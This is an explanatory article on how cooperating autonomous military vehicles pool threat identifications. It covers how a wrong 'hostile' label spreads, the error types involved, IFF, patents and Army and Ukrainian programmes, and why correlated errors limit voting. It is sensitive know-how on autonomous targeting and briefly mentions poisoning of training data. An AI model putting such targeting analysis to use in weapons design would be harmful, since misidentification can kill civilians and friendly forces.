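# Shared Recognition Databases Among Cooperating Autonomous Vehicles: Pooled Attack Data and Wrong Identifications

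## What cooperating vehicles share and how an identification can be wrong

A shared recognition database is a pool of identifications that several vehicles write to and read from. The vehicles may be drones, ground robots, boats or cars. An entry typically gives a position, a time and a label such as "truck", "friendly" or "hostile". The pool may sit on one server, or every vehicle may hold its own copy. Armed forces and road-safety engineers both want such pools because one vehicle's sensors can often detect what a corner or hill hides from another's.

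Military teams that work this way are usually called swarms. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, defined a drone swarm as several uncrewed platforms that share an objective and change their behaviour in response to messages from one another. A hundred drones that people steer separately are not a swarm under this definition. At that time, most swarms carried only sensors, and Kallenborn knew of no true swarm used in combat. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, report that Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems.

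For a military team, the most consequential entries are threat labels. When one vehicle comes under fire, the team traces the shot to a source and labels that source hostile. The network then passes the label to every member, even if it is wrong.

### From a shot to a shared label

In an invented case, three uncrewed ground vehicles, A, B and C, drive along a farm road a few hundred metres apart. A pickup truck stands about 300 metres ahead of A, with a tractor some 25 metres to its right. A man holding a long object is walking between the truck and the tractor. A's microphones register a bang.

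Responding to the bang takes seven steps: detect, locate, associate, classify, identify, share and act. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), part of a study for the US Congress after the Gulf War, describes a shorter version of this chain for human crews. Its review of friendly-fire incidents found that very few came from mechanical malfunction alone. In almost all the incidents, people made a deliberate but mistaken decision to attack, and correct information at any one step could have prevented the attack.

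Detection can fail if A registers a backfire as a shot, in which case every later step analyzes a shot that never happened, or if the noise of A's own engine masks a real shot.

Next, A estimates where the sound came from. An error of five degrees at 300 metres moves the estimated source 26 metres sideways, roughly the gap between the pickup and the tractor. A must also convert "ahead and slightly left" into map coordinates that B and C can use, so any error in A's own position or heading carries into those coordinates. Similarly, misplaced artillery fire in the Second World War often came from a forward observer who placed the target correctly relative to himself but misreported his own position.

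Association means deciding that two reports, or a shot and an object, belong together. The software links the shot to the pickup because the pickup is nearest to the estimated source. But the shooter may be behind a hedge, and software that considers only the objects in view cannot link the shot to him. People take similar shortcuts. The 1993 study describes an informal rule among fighter crews, "guilt by association", which treated any aircraft in formation with a known enemy as hostile. The rule was usually right, but it failed when a friendly fighter was chasing the enemy. In training exercises, air-defence gunners who had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile.

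Classification determines what an object is, while identification determines whose side it is on. A correct classification can still leave the side unknown. In the Gulf War, for example, Syrian allies drove the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqi enemy. Software must first determine whether the man on the farm road is carrying a rifle or a rake, which Kallenborn notes depends on image resolution and on rain, snow or shadow. If it is a rifle, the man may still be a farmer. Better cameras help distinguish a rifle from a rake, but they help much less in determining whether an armed man is a farmer, because that depends on context that may not be in the picture.

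A then sends its entry, which labels the pickup at these coordinates as hostile. B and C receive this conclusion without the sound recording behind it. The Office of Technology Assessment called this indirect identification and gave the example of an artillery crew, which takes a spotter's report as accurate because it cannot confirm it. B is on the far side of a rise and cannot confirm A's entry either.

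The vehicles may then take a detour, alert an operator or, if they are armed and have permission, fire. By then the pickup may have driven off and a delivery van may have parked in its place. Acting precisely does not correct errors made in earlier steps. *Avoiding Fratricide* reports that modern ordnance almost always goes where the crew aims it, and that most friendly-fire incidents happen because the crew aimed at the wrong place.

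### Live tracks, stored records and model updates

The entry about the pickup can take three forms, and the form largely determines how long a mistake lasts and who can correct it.

A live track is a continuously updated report of one object's position, movement and label, which the network shares while some vehicle observes the object. DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield information system, uses this kind of data. According to Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, it shows friendly and enemy positions on a live map and lets units share intelligence securely. A wrong live track usually ends when observation ends, after seconds or minutes. Before that, any vehicle with a better view can supply evidence to correct it, and an operator can change the label if the network allows it.

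The correction may not last. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) set out how the US military should measure the quality of a shared picture of the sky. In such a picture each track has a number, and information about the object is attached to that number. If the system drops the track and later detects the object again under a new number, the information may change or disappear. An operator could relabel the pickup "neutral", but if the system lost track of it behind a barn, it could label the pickup hostile again when it reappeared.

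A stored record, such as a threat signature ("white pickup of this make") or a place ("farmyard, firing position"), outlasts the observation that produced it. It stays in the database without further confirmation from any sensor until a person reviews it or it expires. Whoever administers the database has the authority to correct it, and the correction must reach every copy, including those on vehicles that are out of radio contact.

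A model update changes the recognition software. If developers train on A's footage with the pickup marked hostile, the new model may be more likely to label similar pickups hostile everywhere, and an operator has no single entry to delete. The developers have to find the bad examples and retrain, or go back to an earlier version, and then distribute the corrected model. *Synthetic and federated training* (Thomas, 2026) reports that militaries are increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning. In federated training, each site or vehicle learns from its own data and shares only the changes to the model. Ukraine's uncrewed systems along the front produce more than 50,000 video streams a month, and new data goes into model training every day, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* (2026). In that arrangement, developers train models on pooled video rather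 than having vehicles update one another.

An error can also pass from one form to the next. A false live track becomes a stored record when someone saves it, and that record can become a training example. Poisoning, in which an adversary deliberately corrupts records or training data, exploits the same route.

### Central, leader-based and peer-to-peer networks

In a central network, a remote data centre collects reports from all vehicles and sends back a common picture. *General Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) credits this layout with global coverage but notes that it adds delay. A leader-based network gives the job to one vehicle or a local hub. InternetUA's *Як виглядає рій дронів-убивць зблизька* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on a demonstration in Maryland. An operator picked five patches of pixels on a tank from the lead drone's camera image, and five quadcopters flew the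 last 200 metres to those patches on their own, so one camera's view determined the target for all five. Local hubs respond quickly, but each is a single point of failure, and Kallenborn adds that a central hub gives an enemy an obvious target. In a peer-to-peer network, as *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025) describes it for cars, each vehicle runs its own perception, keeps its own tracks and exchanges compact object reports with no coordinator. Such a network keeps working if one vehicle is lost, but removing an error from it takes more than one deletion. A report may also return by a second route and be mistaken for independent confirmation (double counting), a risk that *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2026) attributes to systems that share finished tracks. The decision rule, which sets how many vehicles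 must agree before a label counts, is chosen separately from the network layout.

### The types of error

| Error | Meaning | On the farm road |
|---|---|---|
| False hostile | A friendly, civilian or harmless object carries a threat label | The farmer's pickup enters the pool as hostile |
| False friendly | A real threat carries a harmless or friendly label | The gunman's van enters the pool as civilian traffic |
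| Wrong location | The label fits the object but the coordinates do not | The gunman's van appears 26 metres away, where the tractor stands |
| Wrong association | The system links two reports, or a shot and an object, that do not belong together | A shot from behind the hedge attaches to the pickup |
| Duplicate | One object appears as two or more tracks | A and B both report the pickup, and C's display shows two |
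| Stale entry | The entry was once right and no longer is | The van has left, but its hostile mark still covers the lay-by |

One event can produce several of these errors. A wrong location often causes a wrong association, which then produces a false hostile. The risk is greater when objects are close together. The SIAP task force names position accuracy as the central factor in whether two nearby objects swap track numbers and identities. If the pickup overtakes the tractor, for example, the "hostile" label can move from one vehicle to the other.

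Military analysts have studied duplicate tracks for decades. "Bad things can happen with extra tracks," says Paul Symborski, an analyst at CNA, a US defence research organisation, who compared what crews at different sites had on their screens. The task force measures ambiguity by dividing the number of tracks that belong to real objects by the number of real objects the system is tracking. A second measure is the share of all tracks that belong to no object. Suppose C's display holds four tracks: two on the pickup, one on the tractor and one on an echo. Ambiguity is 3 divided by 2, or 1.5 (a perfect score is 1), and a quarter of the tracks are spurious.

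The task force also scored "commonality", the share of tracks for which every participant holds the same number, position and identity. A track wrongly identified as hostile still gets a perfect score on this measure if all three vehicles receive the same data. Agreement across a network therefore doesn't show that an identification is correct, and the task force scored correct identification separately, against the true allegiance of each object.

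How quickly an entry goes stale depends on speed. At 50 kilometres an hour, a vehicle travels about 14 metres in a second, so a report that arrives a second late can give the wrong location. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) lists delay, network failure and errors in the vehicles' relative positions among the central obstacles to shared perception.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted some of these errors for connected cars in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*. They ran six systems on simulated traffic from a dataset that averages about 20 labelled vehicles per frame, and separated errors that sharing introduced, where the car alone had been right, from errors that sharing failed to repair. In most configurations, the unrepaired errors outnumbered the introduced ones. When camera-equipped cars exchanged finished detections, the arrangement closest to sharing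 labels, sharing added an average of 2.5 nonexistent objects and 2.0 misplaced ones to each frame. With laser scanners, the figures were 1.1 and zero. Cooperating cars with one type of sensor were still more accurate overall than a car on its own. The systems only had to find other vehicles, not judge their allegiance, so the counts are relevant to misplaced and spurious entries but not to false hostiles.

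### Identification friend or foe

In identification friend or foe (IFF) systems such as the Mark XII, the shooter's device sends a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly vehicle sends back a reply that marks it as a friend. A reliable reply is good evidence of a friend. Silence is ambiguous because the object could be an enemy, a civilian with no transponder, or a friend whose transponder is missing or has failed. *Avoiding Fratricide* therefore describes such systems as friend identifiers only.

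How strongly a vehicle's silence suggests that it is hostile depends on the mix of traffic. Suppose ten vehicles use the farm road in an hour, one hostile, two friendly and seven civilian, and nine in ten friendly transponders work. Before any query, a given vehicle has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile. After a query, the silent group contains the hostile vehicle, the seven civilian vehicles and an average of 0.2 friendly vehicles, so a silent vehicle has a 1 in 8.2 chance of being hostile, or about 12 per cent. With five hostile and five friendly vehicles and no civilians, silence would raise the chance from 50 to 91 per cent.

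Practice has often been harsher than this logic. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989), an aircraft that failed to prove itself friendly would "almost certainly" count as hostile and draw fire. According to the 1993 study, fighters guarding an aircraft carrier treat an unknown approaching aircraft as hostile unless it shows that it is friendly or at least harmless, because one attacker who gets through can do enormous damage. Fighters defending a wide area, with further layers of defence behind them, wait for positive evidence of an enemy. A team of vehicles needs the same kind of rule, and whoever writes it decides in advance how the team will treat a silent pickup.

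### Public error rates and other evidence

A short search of public sources in December 2026 found no error rate for a deployed autonomous team. The nearest figure is for Avengers, a Ukrainian platform that searches drone and camera video for enemy equipment and assists human operators. It can identify 70 per cent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, which implies that it misses about three in ten. This figure does not show how many of its detections are civilian vehicles, friendly vehicles or nothing at all. Avengers makes 12,000 automatic detections a week, according to the Ministry's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, so each percentage point of false detections would mean 120 wrong entries a week.

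Error rates are not available, so the evidence comes from other sources. Patents and programme documents show what designers intended, and probability theory shows what pooling should do under stated assumptions. Engineers have measured how well sensors trace gunfire, and researchers have run experiments with false reports and with people who check a machine's identification. Investigators have reconstructed real misidentifications in detail, mostly in networks with human crews. Legal analysis covers responsibility, though largely by extension from older weapons.

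## What patents and military programmes say these systems share

Patents and programme documents are the most detailed public descriptions of how cooperating vehicles would exchange threat reports. A patent shows how a design could work, but the inventor may not have built it. Army announcements and budgets show what an army wanted and paid for, and a demonstration shows that a system worked on that occasion. The Lockheed Martin, iRobot and US Army documents give no figure for how often identifications were wrong.

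### Lockheed Martin's hostile-fire network

*System, Method, and Computer Program Product for Indicating Hostile Fire* (Moraites, McPhail and Sobiski, 2017), written for the US arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, describes a network in which a vehicle under fire warns the others. Its main example is a pair of helicopters, but the vehicles can also be drones, tanks or trucks.

An infrared camera on the first helicopter picks up the heat of a bullet or grenade, which appears as a trail of pixels across the image. Software measures how fast the trail moves and how quickly that speed changes, then multiplies the two figures. The closer the shot passes, the larger the product. In a worked example with a bullet travelling at 1,000 metres a second, the product is 45 for a shot that passes 10 metres away and 0.5 for one that passes 50 metres away. The software treats the shot as hostile if the product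 exceeds a set threshold, for which the patent gives no value.

"Hostile" here describes a shot's path relative to one vehicle, not the side of the person who fired. One illustration shows a friendly soldier and two enemy fighters, only one of whom is aiming at the helicopter. The software would label that fighter's shot hostile and the other enemy's shot non-hostile, because the second shot does not pass near the helicopter. By the same test, a friendly soldier's bullet would count as hostile if it passed close enough.

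The label can change meaning when another crew receives it. If their display shows only the word "hostile", they will probably read it as "enemy". The label would also apply to a place instead of a single shot if, as Moraites and colleagues suggest, the second helicopter did without the heavy sensors and relied on the first to warn it of a "hostile zone".

The second helicopter can store the live warning as a record and pass it on to other vehicles or to a base. If both helicopters have cameras, they can combine their views to estimate where the shot came from. In some versions the crew gets a warning on a screen, by sound or through a vibrating seat, and chooses what to do. In others the system automatically changes course, releases countermeasures or sends a weapon to the estimated origin, without anyone having to review the label first.

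The stored record can include the first helicopter's position, course, speed and altitude, and the time. That is usually enough to work out which vehicle made the observation. The record can also include the probability that the shot hit the vehicle or will hit it, but the design has no figure for the probability that the shooter is an enemy. It also gives no margin of error for the shot's origin, although it allows the sender to report an area instead of a point.

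The patent describes no way to withdraw a report, no expiry time and no check for duplicates. Suppose that on the farm road, A reports fire from the pickup, and B saves the report and resends it to C. A's operator then learns that a friendly patrol fired the shot from behind the hedge. A has no way to make B and C delete their copies, so both may keep avoiding or targeting the pickup after A has dropped the report. C may also hold copies of the report from both A and B, and could count them as two shots unless its software compares the times and positions.

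An engineer could solve much of this by giving each report a number, an expiry time and a matching cancellation message that every vehicle has to forward. Vehicles out of radio contact would still miss the cancellation, so they would have to rely on the expiry time. Lockheed Martin may have planned to add these functions in a product or to use an existing military data link for them.

The patent's claims, which define what it legally protects, are narrower than its description. They cover the calculation, storing data and sending one vehicle's result to another. Retransmission and the automatic use of weapons appear only as options in the description. This shows that the inventors considered these features, but it doesn't show that they planned to sell them.

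### iRobot's pursuit teams

iRobot, whose best-known products are robot vacuum cleaners, had patented another kind of sharing five years earlier. Cheung, Yamauchi and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative engagement for target identification and tracking*, describe small aircraft and ground robots that follow a person or vehicle through a city. Buildings often block the view, so the team tries to keep at least one vehicle in sight of the target.

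The operator chooses the target by marking it in the video. Cheung and colleagues leave this step to a person because adversaries look so different from one another and appear against so many backgrounds. Software then follows the marked object by separating its pixels from the pixels around it, and alerts the operator if it is about to lose track. If the operator's mark is too large, the software may learn the background along with the target and follow the wrong thing.

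The vehicles share a live track of the target. Each one sends its estimate of the target's position and movement with a covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain the estimate is in each direction. For example, a ground robot may measure the direction to the target more accurately than the distance, while an aircraft off to the side can measure that distance better. The receiving software uses the matrix to give each vehicle more weight where its measurement is better, which it could not do with only a coordinate or a "hostile" label.

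The design also deals with repeated reports. It has no central computer for merging tracks, so each vehicle merges what its neighbours send, and the same observation can arrive twice. When two vehicles connect, they first identify the information they already share. Suppose A holds two units of information about the target's position and B holds three, but one of B's units came from A and is among A's two. The correct total is four units, but simple addition gives five. Information here is the inverse of the squared error, so vehicles that counted five would underestimate the error in the target's position by about a tenth. Cheung and colleagues say that the exchange avoids double counting, but they give no formula for finding the shared part, and they note that it becomes more complex as vehicles join and leave the network.

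All of this improves the estimate of where the target is. If the operator marks a farmer instead of a gunman, adding a third or fourth robot will make the tracking of the farmer more accurate, and the shared track includes no estimate of whether the operator marked the right person.

The robots can also switch to the wrong person while following a target. In the patent, when the target enters a building, an aircraft circles and tells the ground robots when that person comes out. The patent does not explain how the aircraft would tell the target from someone else who leaves by the same door. From above, it could easily confuse two people in similar coats.

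The patent includes one kind of stored record, a no-go area that an operator can draw on the map and that every vehicle's route will avoid. To simplify the calculation, the design assumes that ground obstacles are stationary, although its examples include traffic and crowds. The patent sets no expiry time for no-go areas, so a road could stay closed on the map long after a crowd has left.

Here too, the claims are narrower than the description. They cover the vehicles, the exchange of target positions at set intervals and the operator's ability to take over. They do not mention merging estimates or avoiding double counting, so a company could build the claimed system without that safeguard.

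### ATR-MCAS and what became of it

The US Army's Aided Threat Recognition from Mobile Cooperative and Autonomous Sensors (ATR-MCAS) project aimed to have software find and classify threats. *Aided Detection on the Future Battlefield* (Ferraris, 2020), written for the Army, described the system as a network of air and ground vehicles that would search an area, classify what they found and send basic information about threats to soldiers. The reports would appear on a common operating picture, a shared map that combines them. Another program would then recommend which threats the soldiers should deal with first.

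The map entries are live tracks, and they pass through two pieces of software before a soldier acts on them. The ranking program relies on the labels it receives, so an object wrongly labelled hostile could appear at the top of its list with a recommendation attached. As part of the project, the Army and Carnegie Mellon University also spent five days in January 2020 collecting images at Fort Hunter Liggett in California. They planned to label the images and use them to train updated versions of the recognition software.

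Soldiers would keep full control over how they reacted and could choose what to see, according to FedScoop's *The Army working on a battlefield AI 'teammate' for soldiers*. A tank driver might set the display to show only enemy tanks, or watch the video with the software's labels drawn on it. The first setting is easier to use, but it would hide an enemy tank that the software had labelled as a truck. A friendly tank labelled as an enemy would still appear, and the driver might recognise it.

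In early 2020 the system was a long way from use. *Army working on autonomous threat recognition project* (Gill, 2020) reported that Brigadier General Matt Easley, who directed the Army's Artificial Intelligence Task Force, called creating a common picture the key research problem. The pandemic had delayed a network check from April to June, and a first demonstration was due in September. Easley expected use at scale to take a "number of years" because sharing information across a whole division is much harder than sharing it among a few vehicles.

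The project's later history is harder to follow. In its annual technology experiment, Project Convergence 2021, the Army assigned an area to four small drones and four robotic ground vehicles, which decided how to search it together and how to report threats to the command post. Breaking Defense's *Robotic vehicles, drones coordinate recon at Army's Project Convergence 21* (2021) does not mention ATR-MCAS, but the exercise had the same aim. Separate software called Firestorm recommended to human operators which weapon should fire.

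Colonel Andre' Abadie, one of the planners, described how a vehicle that has tentatively identified an enemy tank could query the others about whether they detect a tank from their angle. In Lockheed Martin's design, a vehicle that receives an identification can simply accept it. Under Abadie's arrangement, it checks with its own sensors, so a bad viewing angle is less likely to mislead the whole team. The check is weaker if both vehicles run the same recognition software. It also covers only whether the object is a tank, which was not enough to tell which side a tank was on in the Gulf War.

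Abadie also explained why the Army avoids the laser scanners that many self-driving cars carry. An enemy can detect the laser, and "it lights me up like a Christmas tree", he said. In the simulations of connected cars by Guo and colleagues, sharing introduced fewer errors with laser scanners than with cameras. The camera results are the closer comparison for a military team that has to stay hidden.

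Budget documents give the best clue to what happened to ATR-MCAS. HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies* summarises an Army research budget for 2024 that includes a project called "ATR Using Multiple Cooperative Sensors", which the summary abbreviates to MCAS. The project's purpose, to have teams of air and ground sensors find, identify and track targets together, is almost identical to that of ATR-MCAS. It is probably the same effort under a shorter name, though the summary does not confirm this. HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Advanced Technologies* lists a companion project at the next stage of development.

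According to HigherGov, the 2026 request still lists the project under applied research, well short of the stage at which an army buys equipment. The Army asked for $13.7 million for the whole budget line, down from the $22.2 million it had forecast for 2026 two budgets earlier. That line also funds work on maintenance, intelligence analysis and personnel, and the summaries give no separate figure for the sensor project, so it is unclear whether the cut affected it. One of the line's new projects for 2026 is research on trusted AI and countering adversarial threats.

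A separate Army programme, begun in 2019, was closer to being fielded. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) reports that the programme's aided target recognition for small drones had "not yet been fielded" in August 2025. In a trial at Fort Irwin in California, a drone took off, searched an area and sent back the targets it had detected without further human help. The detections went to a map on equipment that soldiers already carry. The shared data were again live tracks, and the soldiers still chose which detection to put forward for attack.

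defence-industry.eu's *U.S. Army advances multi-domain sensor fusion in Europe* describes an exercise in which acoustic sensors detected enemy forces and uncrewed vehicles confirmed them before a strike. Microphones and cameras tend to fail for different reasons, so this is a better check than a second microphone would be. A camera can show that vehicles are at the reported place, but whether it can show whose they are depends on what is in view. In an exercise the organisers know where the opposing force is, and there may be no farmers nearby to mistake for it.

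By August 2026 the Army was testing a much larger pool, its Next Generation Command and Control platform. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the platform brings together more than 40 applications and describes it as potentially one of the military's "most attractive hacking targets". A platform of this size could send everyone a correction at once, or a wrong label from a sensor or an intruder.

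### Ukraine's footage and federated training

Ukraine pools labelled combat footage to update models. People decide which clips to include, which labels are right and when a new model is good enough to release. These decisions now affect allies too, because Ukraine is opening the collection to them. Correcting a wrong label in the original collection is easier than making sure every ally that trained on the clip learns of the error and retrains. That would be simpler if allies trained their models on Ukrainian servers than if they took copies of the footage home.

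Correctly labelled data can also lead to wrong identifications. Footage from a front line may contain few civilian vehicles, since most civilians have left. A model trained on it could treat almost any pickup as military, and would then wrongly identify many more vehicles as hostile in a town where civilians still drive. An ally would need to test the model on local traffic before using it, rather than rely on accuracy figures from Ukraine.

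Militaries are considering real-time battlefield learning to keep up with new threats, according to Thomas. Federated training would let vehicles share what they learn without pooling their footage. In the usual method, a server averages the model adjustments that the vehicles send back, normally giving more weight to vehicles with more images, and sends out the combined model for another round.

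Suppose A has 300 images and B and C have 100 each. A's adjustments then make up 60 per cent of the average. If many of A's images show the farmer's pickup with a hostile label, B and C will receive a model that also tends to label it hostile, although neither has ever seen the pickup. With pooled video, a developer who notices the problem can search the clips and correct the label. A federated system's server has only the adjustments, which are long lists of numbers, so its operators cannot search the images for the mistake. Without the images, it is also harder to notice a captured vehicle that deliberately sends harmful adjustments.

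People can still test the combined model before they release it, but learning in real time leaves them less time to do so. If no person is available to label the images, the vehicle may have to use its own identifications as labels, and its software then trains on its own mistakes.

### The Auterion demonstration

In the Maryland demonstration reported in August 2026, the drone software company Auterion shared much simpler data, the aim points that an operator had marked in the lead drone's image. The marks had to last only for the final approach, so they are closest to a live track.

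The operator decided that the object was a tank, that it was a target and where each drone should strike. The drones only had to find the marked points again from their own positions. This is difficult at speed, and success is good evidence that one person can direct several drones with a single image. However, a demonstration with a single tank would not test whether a drone might confuse two similar tanks parked side by side. It also could not measure how well the drones tell an enemy tank from a friendly one, because the operator had already made that decision.

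## When pooling reports reduces error and when it multiplies it

A second report about an object can turn a weak suspicion into near certainty or add nothing, depending mainly on whether the two reports are independent. Reports are independent when a mistake by one sensor does not make the other more likely to be wrong about the same object. Most methods of fusion (combining several reports into one estimate) assume independence. Graf (2026) warns in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that this assumption "fails routinely" in groups of robots that share information.

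### One, two and three independent reports

Suppose vehicles A, B and C see 10,000 objects, 100 of which are hostile. Each vehicle's sensor flags 90 per cent of hostile objects and 5 per cent of harmless ones. One sensor therefore flags 90 of the 100 hostile objects and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A flagged object has only a 15 per cent chance of being hostile, because harmless objects are much more common.

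If a second, independent sensor checks the flagged objects, it flags 81 of the 90 hostile ones and about 25 of the 495 harmless ones. An object that both sensors flag has a 77 per cent chance of being hostile. A third independent flag raises the chance to 98 per cent.

Bayes' rule gives the same results with less counting. A flag is 18 times as likely for a hostile object as for a harmless one (90 divided by 5), a figure called the likelihood ratio. The odds that an object is hostile start at 1 to 99, and each independent flag multiplies them by 18, giving 18 to 99 after one flag, 324 to 99 after two, and 5,832 to 99 after three.

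The base rate, the share of objects that are hostile, matters here as it did for silent transponders. If one object in ten were hostile, a single flag would mean a 67 per cent chance that the flagged object was hostile. If one in a thousand were hostile, two independent flags would mean only a 24 per cent chance. The number of harmless objects that resemble a target also varies by place. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, expects far fewer false alarms when searching for a missile launcher in the desert than for a command van near a highway intersection.

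A sensor that examines an object and does not flag it also provides evidence. Each sensor leaves 95 per cent of harmless objects and 10 per cent of hostile ones unflagged, so a non-flag divides the odds that the object is hostile by 9.5. If A flags the farmer's pickup but B and C examine it and do not flag it, the chance that it is hostile falls to 0.2 per cent. In a network that shares only threat labels, the results from B and C never enter the pool, and the estimate stays at 15 per cent.

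The arithmetic also assumes that all the reports concern the same object. In simulations of connected cars, *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) found that satellite positioning errors were enough to make the software register vehicles that did not exist, an average of four in one scenario. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2026) found these "ghosts" even when positioning error and sensor noise were low, particularly close to the car. When a report is registered as a duplicate vehicle, it cannot be used to confirm or contradict other reports of the real one.

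### Counting one observation several times

Now suppose that only A has observed the pickup. B and C store A's report and resend it, as vehicles in the Lockheed Martin design can. If the operator's software treats the three messages as independent, it multiplies the odds by 18 three times and shows a 98 per cent chance that the pickup is hostile. The relays contain no new observation, so the actual chance is still 15 per cent.

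Two vehicles are enough to create the problem. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two estimators that take turns sending each other their estimate of the same quantity, and each merges what it receives as if it were new information. Suppose A and B each start with one unit of information about the pickup's position. When A sends its estimate, B counts two units. B's reply brings A to three, and the next four messages bring the recipient's count to 5, 8, 13 and 21. After six messages A counts 21 units, although the two vehicles started with two between them and have made no new observations. A then underestimates the error in the pickup's position by a factor of more than three.

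Overlap can be harder to spot than a repeated message. Two vehicles may rely on the same map, or one vehicle's data may already include the other's measurements, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out. In *Collaborative Localization for Micro Aerial Vehicles* (2019), small drones have correlated position estimates because they exchanged data earlier in the flight. The drones keep no record of how strong that correlation is, so they cannot subtract it later.

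Whether pooling reduces error also depends on what the vehicles send. *Optimization of Collective Bayesian Decision-Making in a Swarm of Miniaturized Vibration-Sensing Robots* (2024) compared several ways of sharing information. In one, each robot kept broadcasting its latest observation. In another, a robot that had reached a final decision broadcast that decision instead, which pushed undecided robots towards the same answer. This can help a group agree, but the push is just as strong when the first robot to decide is wrong.

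### Any, majority or all

Many systems skip the probabilities and count votes. With the same three independent sensors, the choice of decision rule has a large effect:

| Decision rule | Harmless objects flagged | Hostile objects flagged | Chance that a flagged object is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 90% | 15% |
| Any of three | 14.3% | 99.9% | 7% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 97.2% | 58% |
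| All three | 0.01% | 72.9% | 98% |

Under "any", a harmless object avoids being flagged only if all three sensors classify it correctly, which happens 85.7 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). The rule almost never misses a threat, but its flags are less reliable than those of one sensor, and a single deliberately false report is enough to trigger one. Flags under "all" are trustworthy, but the rule misses more than a quarter of hostile objects. "Majority" misses fewer threats and raises fewer false alarms than a single sensor, though about four in ten of the objects it flags are still harmless.

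The "any" rule may be reasonable for deciding whether to take a detour, because a false alarm causes a delay of only a few minutes. But firing on an object with only a 7 per cent chance of being hostile would be indefensible. The choice of rule is also a legal matter, because it sets in advance how much doubt is acceptable.

Counting votes makes full use of the reports only when every sensor is equally reliable. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) reviews an alternative that weights each vote according to its sensor's error rates. If two sensors each have a likelihood ratio of 3, their flags together multiply the odds by 9. A single flag from a sensor with a ratio of 18 multiplies the odds by 18, but a simple count would give the pair more weight. The weighted rule is exact only if the error rates are known and the sensors err independently.

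With real recognition software, voting helps much less than it does in the table. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran five different programs on images from a driving simulator and combined their detections under all three kinds of rule. The best single program scored 0.588 on a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Four programs together scored 0.609 when at least half had to agree, but adding a fifth, the weakest, lowered the score to 0.559. When all five had to agree, the score was 0.410.

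They also tried five cameras, a few tens of centimetres apart, with one program. The combined score was lower than the centre camera's under every rule, partly because they scored all five cameras on the objects visible from the centre, and the outer cameras could not always see those objects properly.

### Errors that vehicles make together

No voting rule can correct an error that every program makes. In the same experiment, pairs of programs from YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, both went wrong on about 15 per cent of the objects in an average image. In the pair with the least overlap, which combined two different designs, both programs went wrong on 7 per cent.

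Vehicles that shared no software would still make some of the same mistakes, because some harmless objects look more like targets than others. Jacques gives an example with three types of harmless object, which a sensor mistakes for a target 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the time, or 10 per cent on average in the mix he assumes. If one sensor makes the mistake, the object is more likely to be of the most confusing type, so the chance that a second sensor makes it too rises to 14.5 per cent. Jacques concludes that the assumption of independent behaviour is "not strictly valid".

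Statisticians measure such overlap with a correlation, r, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The example from Jacques corresponds to an r of only 0.05. A group of n sensors with equal correlations is worth about this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten vehicles with r = 0.5, the effective number is 10 divided by 5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more vehicles barely helps, because that number cannot exceed 1/r, which here is 2.

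The formula describes how well averaging reduces error, so the chance that the pickup is hostile has to be calculated separately. With r = 0.5, once A has wrongly flagged a harmless object, the chance that B will do the same rises from 5 to 52.5 per cent. Two flags then mean a 25 per cent chance that the pickup is hostile, instead of 77 per cent. In the simplest model, where the vehicles either all share one outcome or all err separately, a third or even a tenth flag does not raise that chance.

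Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effective number for nine AI language models that judged how pairs of short texts were related. The models came from seven families, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made them worth 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for independent voters of the same accuracy. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 such judges for product data, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes but still did better than any single judge.

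In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested networks that classify images, a task closer to recognising a pickup than reading text is. Even when the networks had different designs and learned from separate data, their errors had a correlation of about 0.60. At that level, reports from ten vehicles are worth only as much as 1.6 independent reports. Special training could bring the correlation down to zero, but the individual networks then became less accurate. Giving the networks different views of an object worked better, though their errors were still far from independent. The images were simple ones, such as handwritten characters, so the 0.60 figure may not apply to vehicles on a road.

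A military team would probably do worse, because its vehicles would likely all run the same recognition program, which is cheaper to buy and maintain. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) makes the general point that copies of one AI model often share systematic errors, which can outweigh anything gained from combining their answers. If vehicle A's software mistakes a rake for a rifle, vehicle B's copy is likely to make the same mistake from a similar angle.

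Mixing types of sensor can reduce the overlap in their errors, as with the microphones and cameras in the US Army's exercise. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that direct sunlight can blind a camera without affecting radar, but a software fault that freezes or delays data before the system combines it can affect both. The surroundings can also mislead several receivers at once. In *When Weak Reports Matter*, Lin (2026) simulated drones that locate objects from radio echoes and found that shared reflections produced false confirmations.

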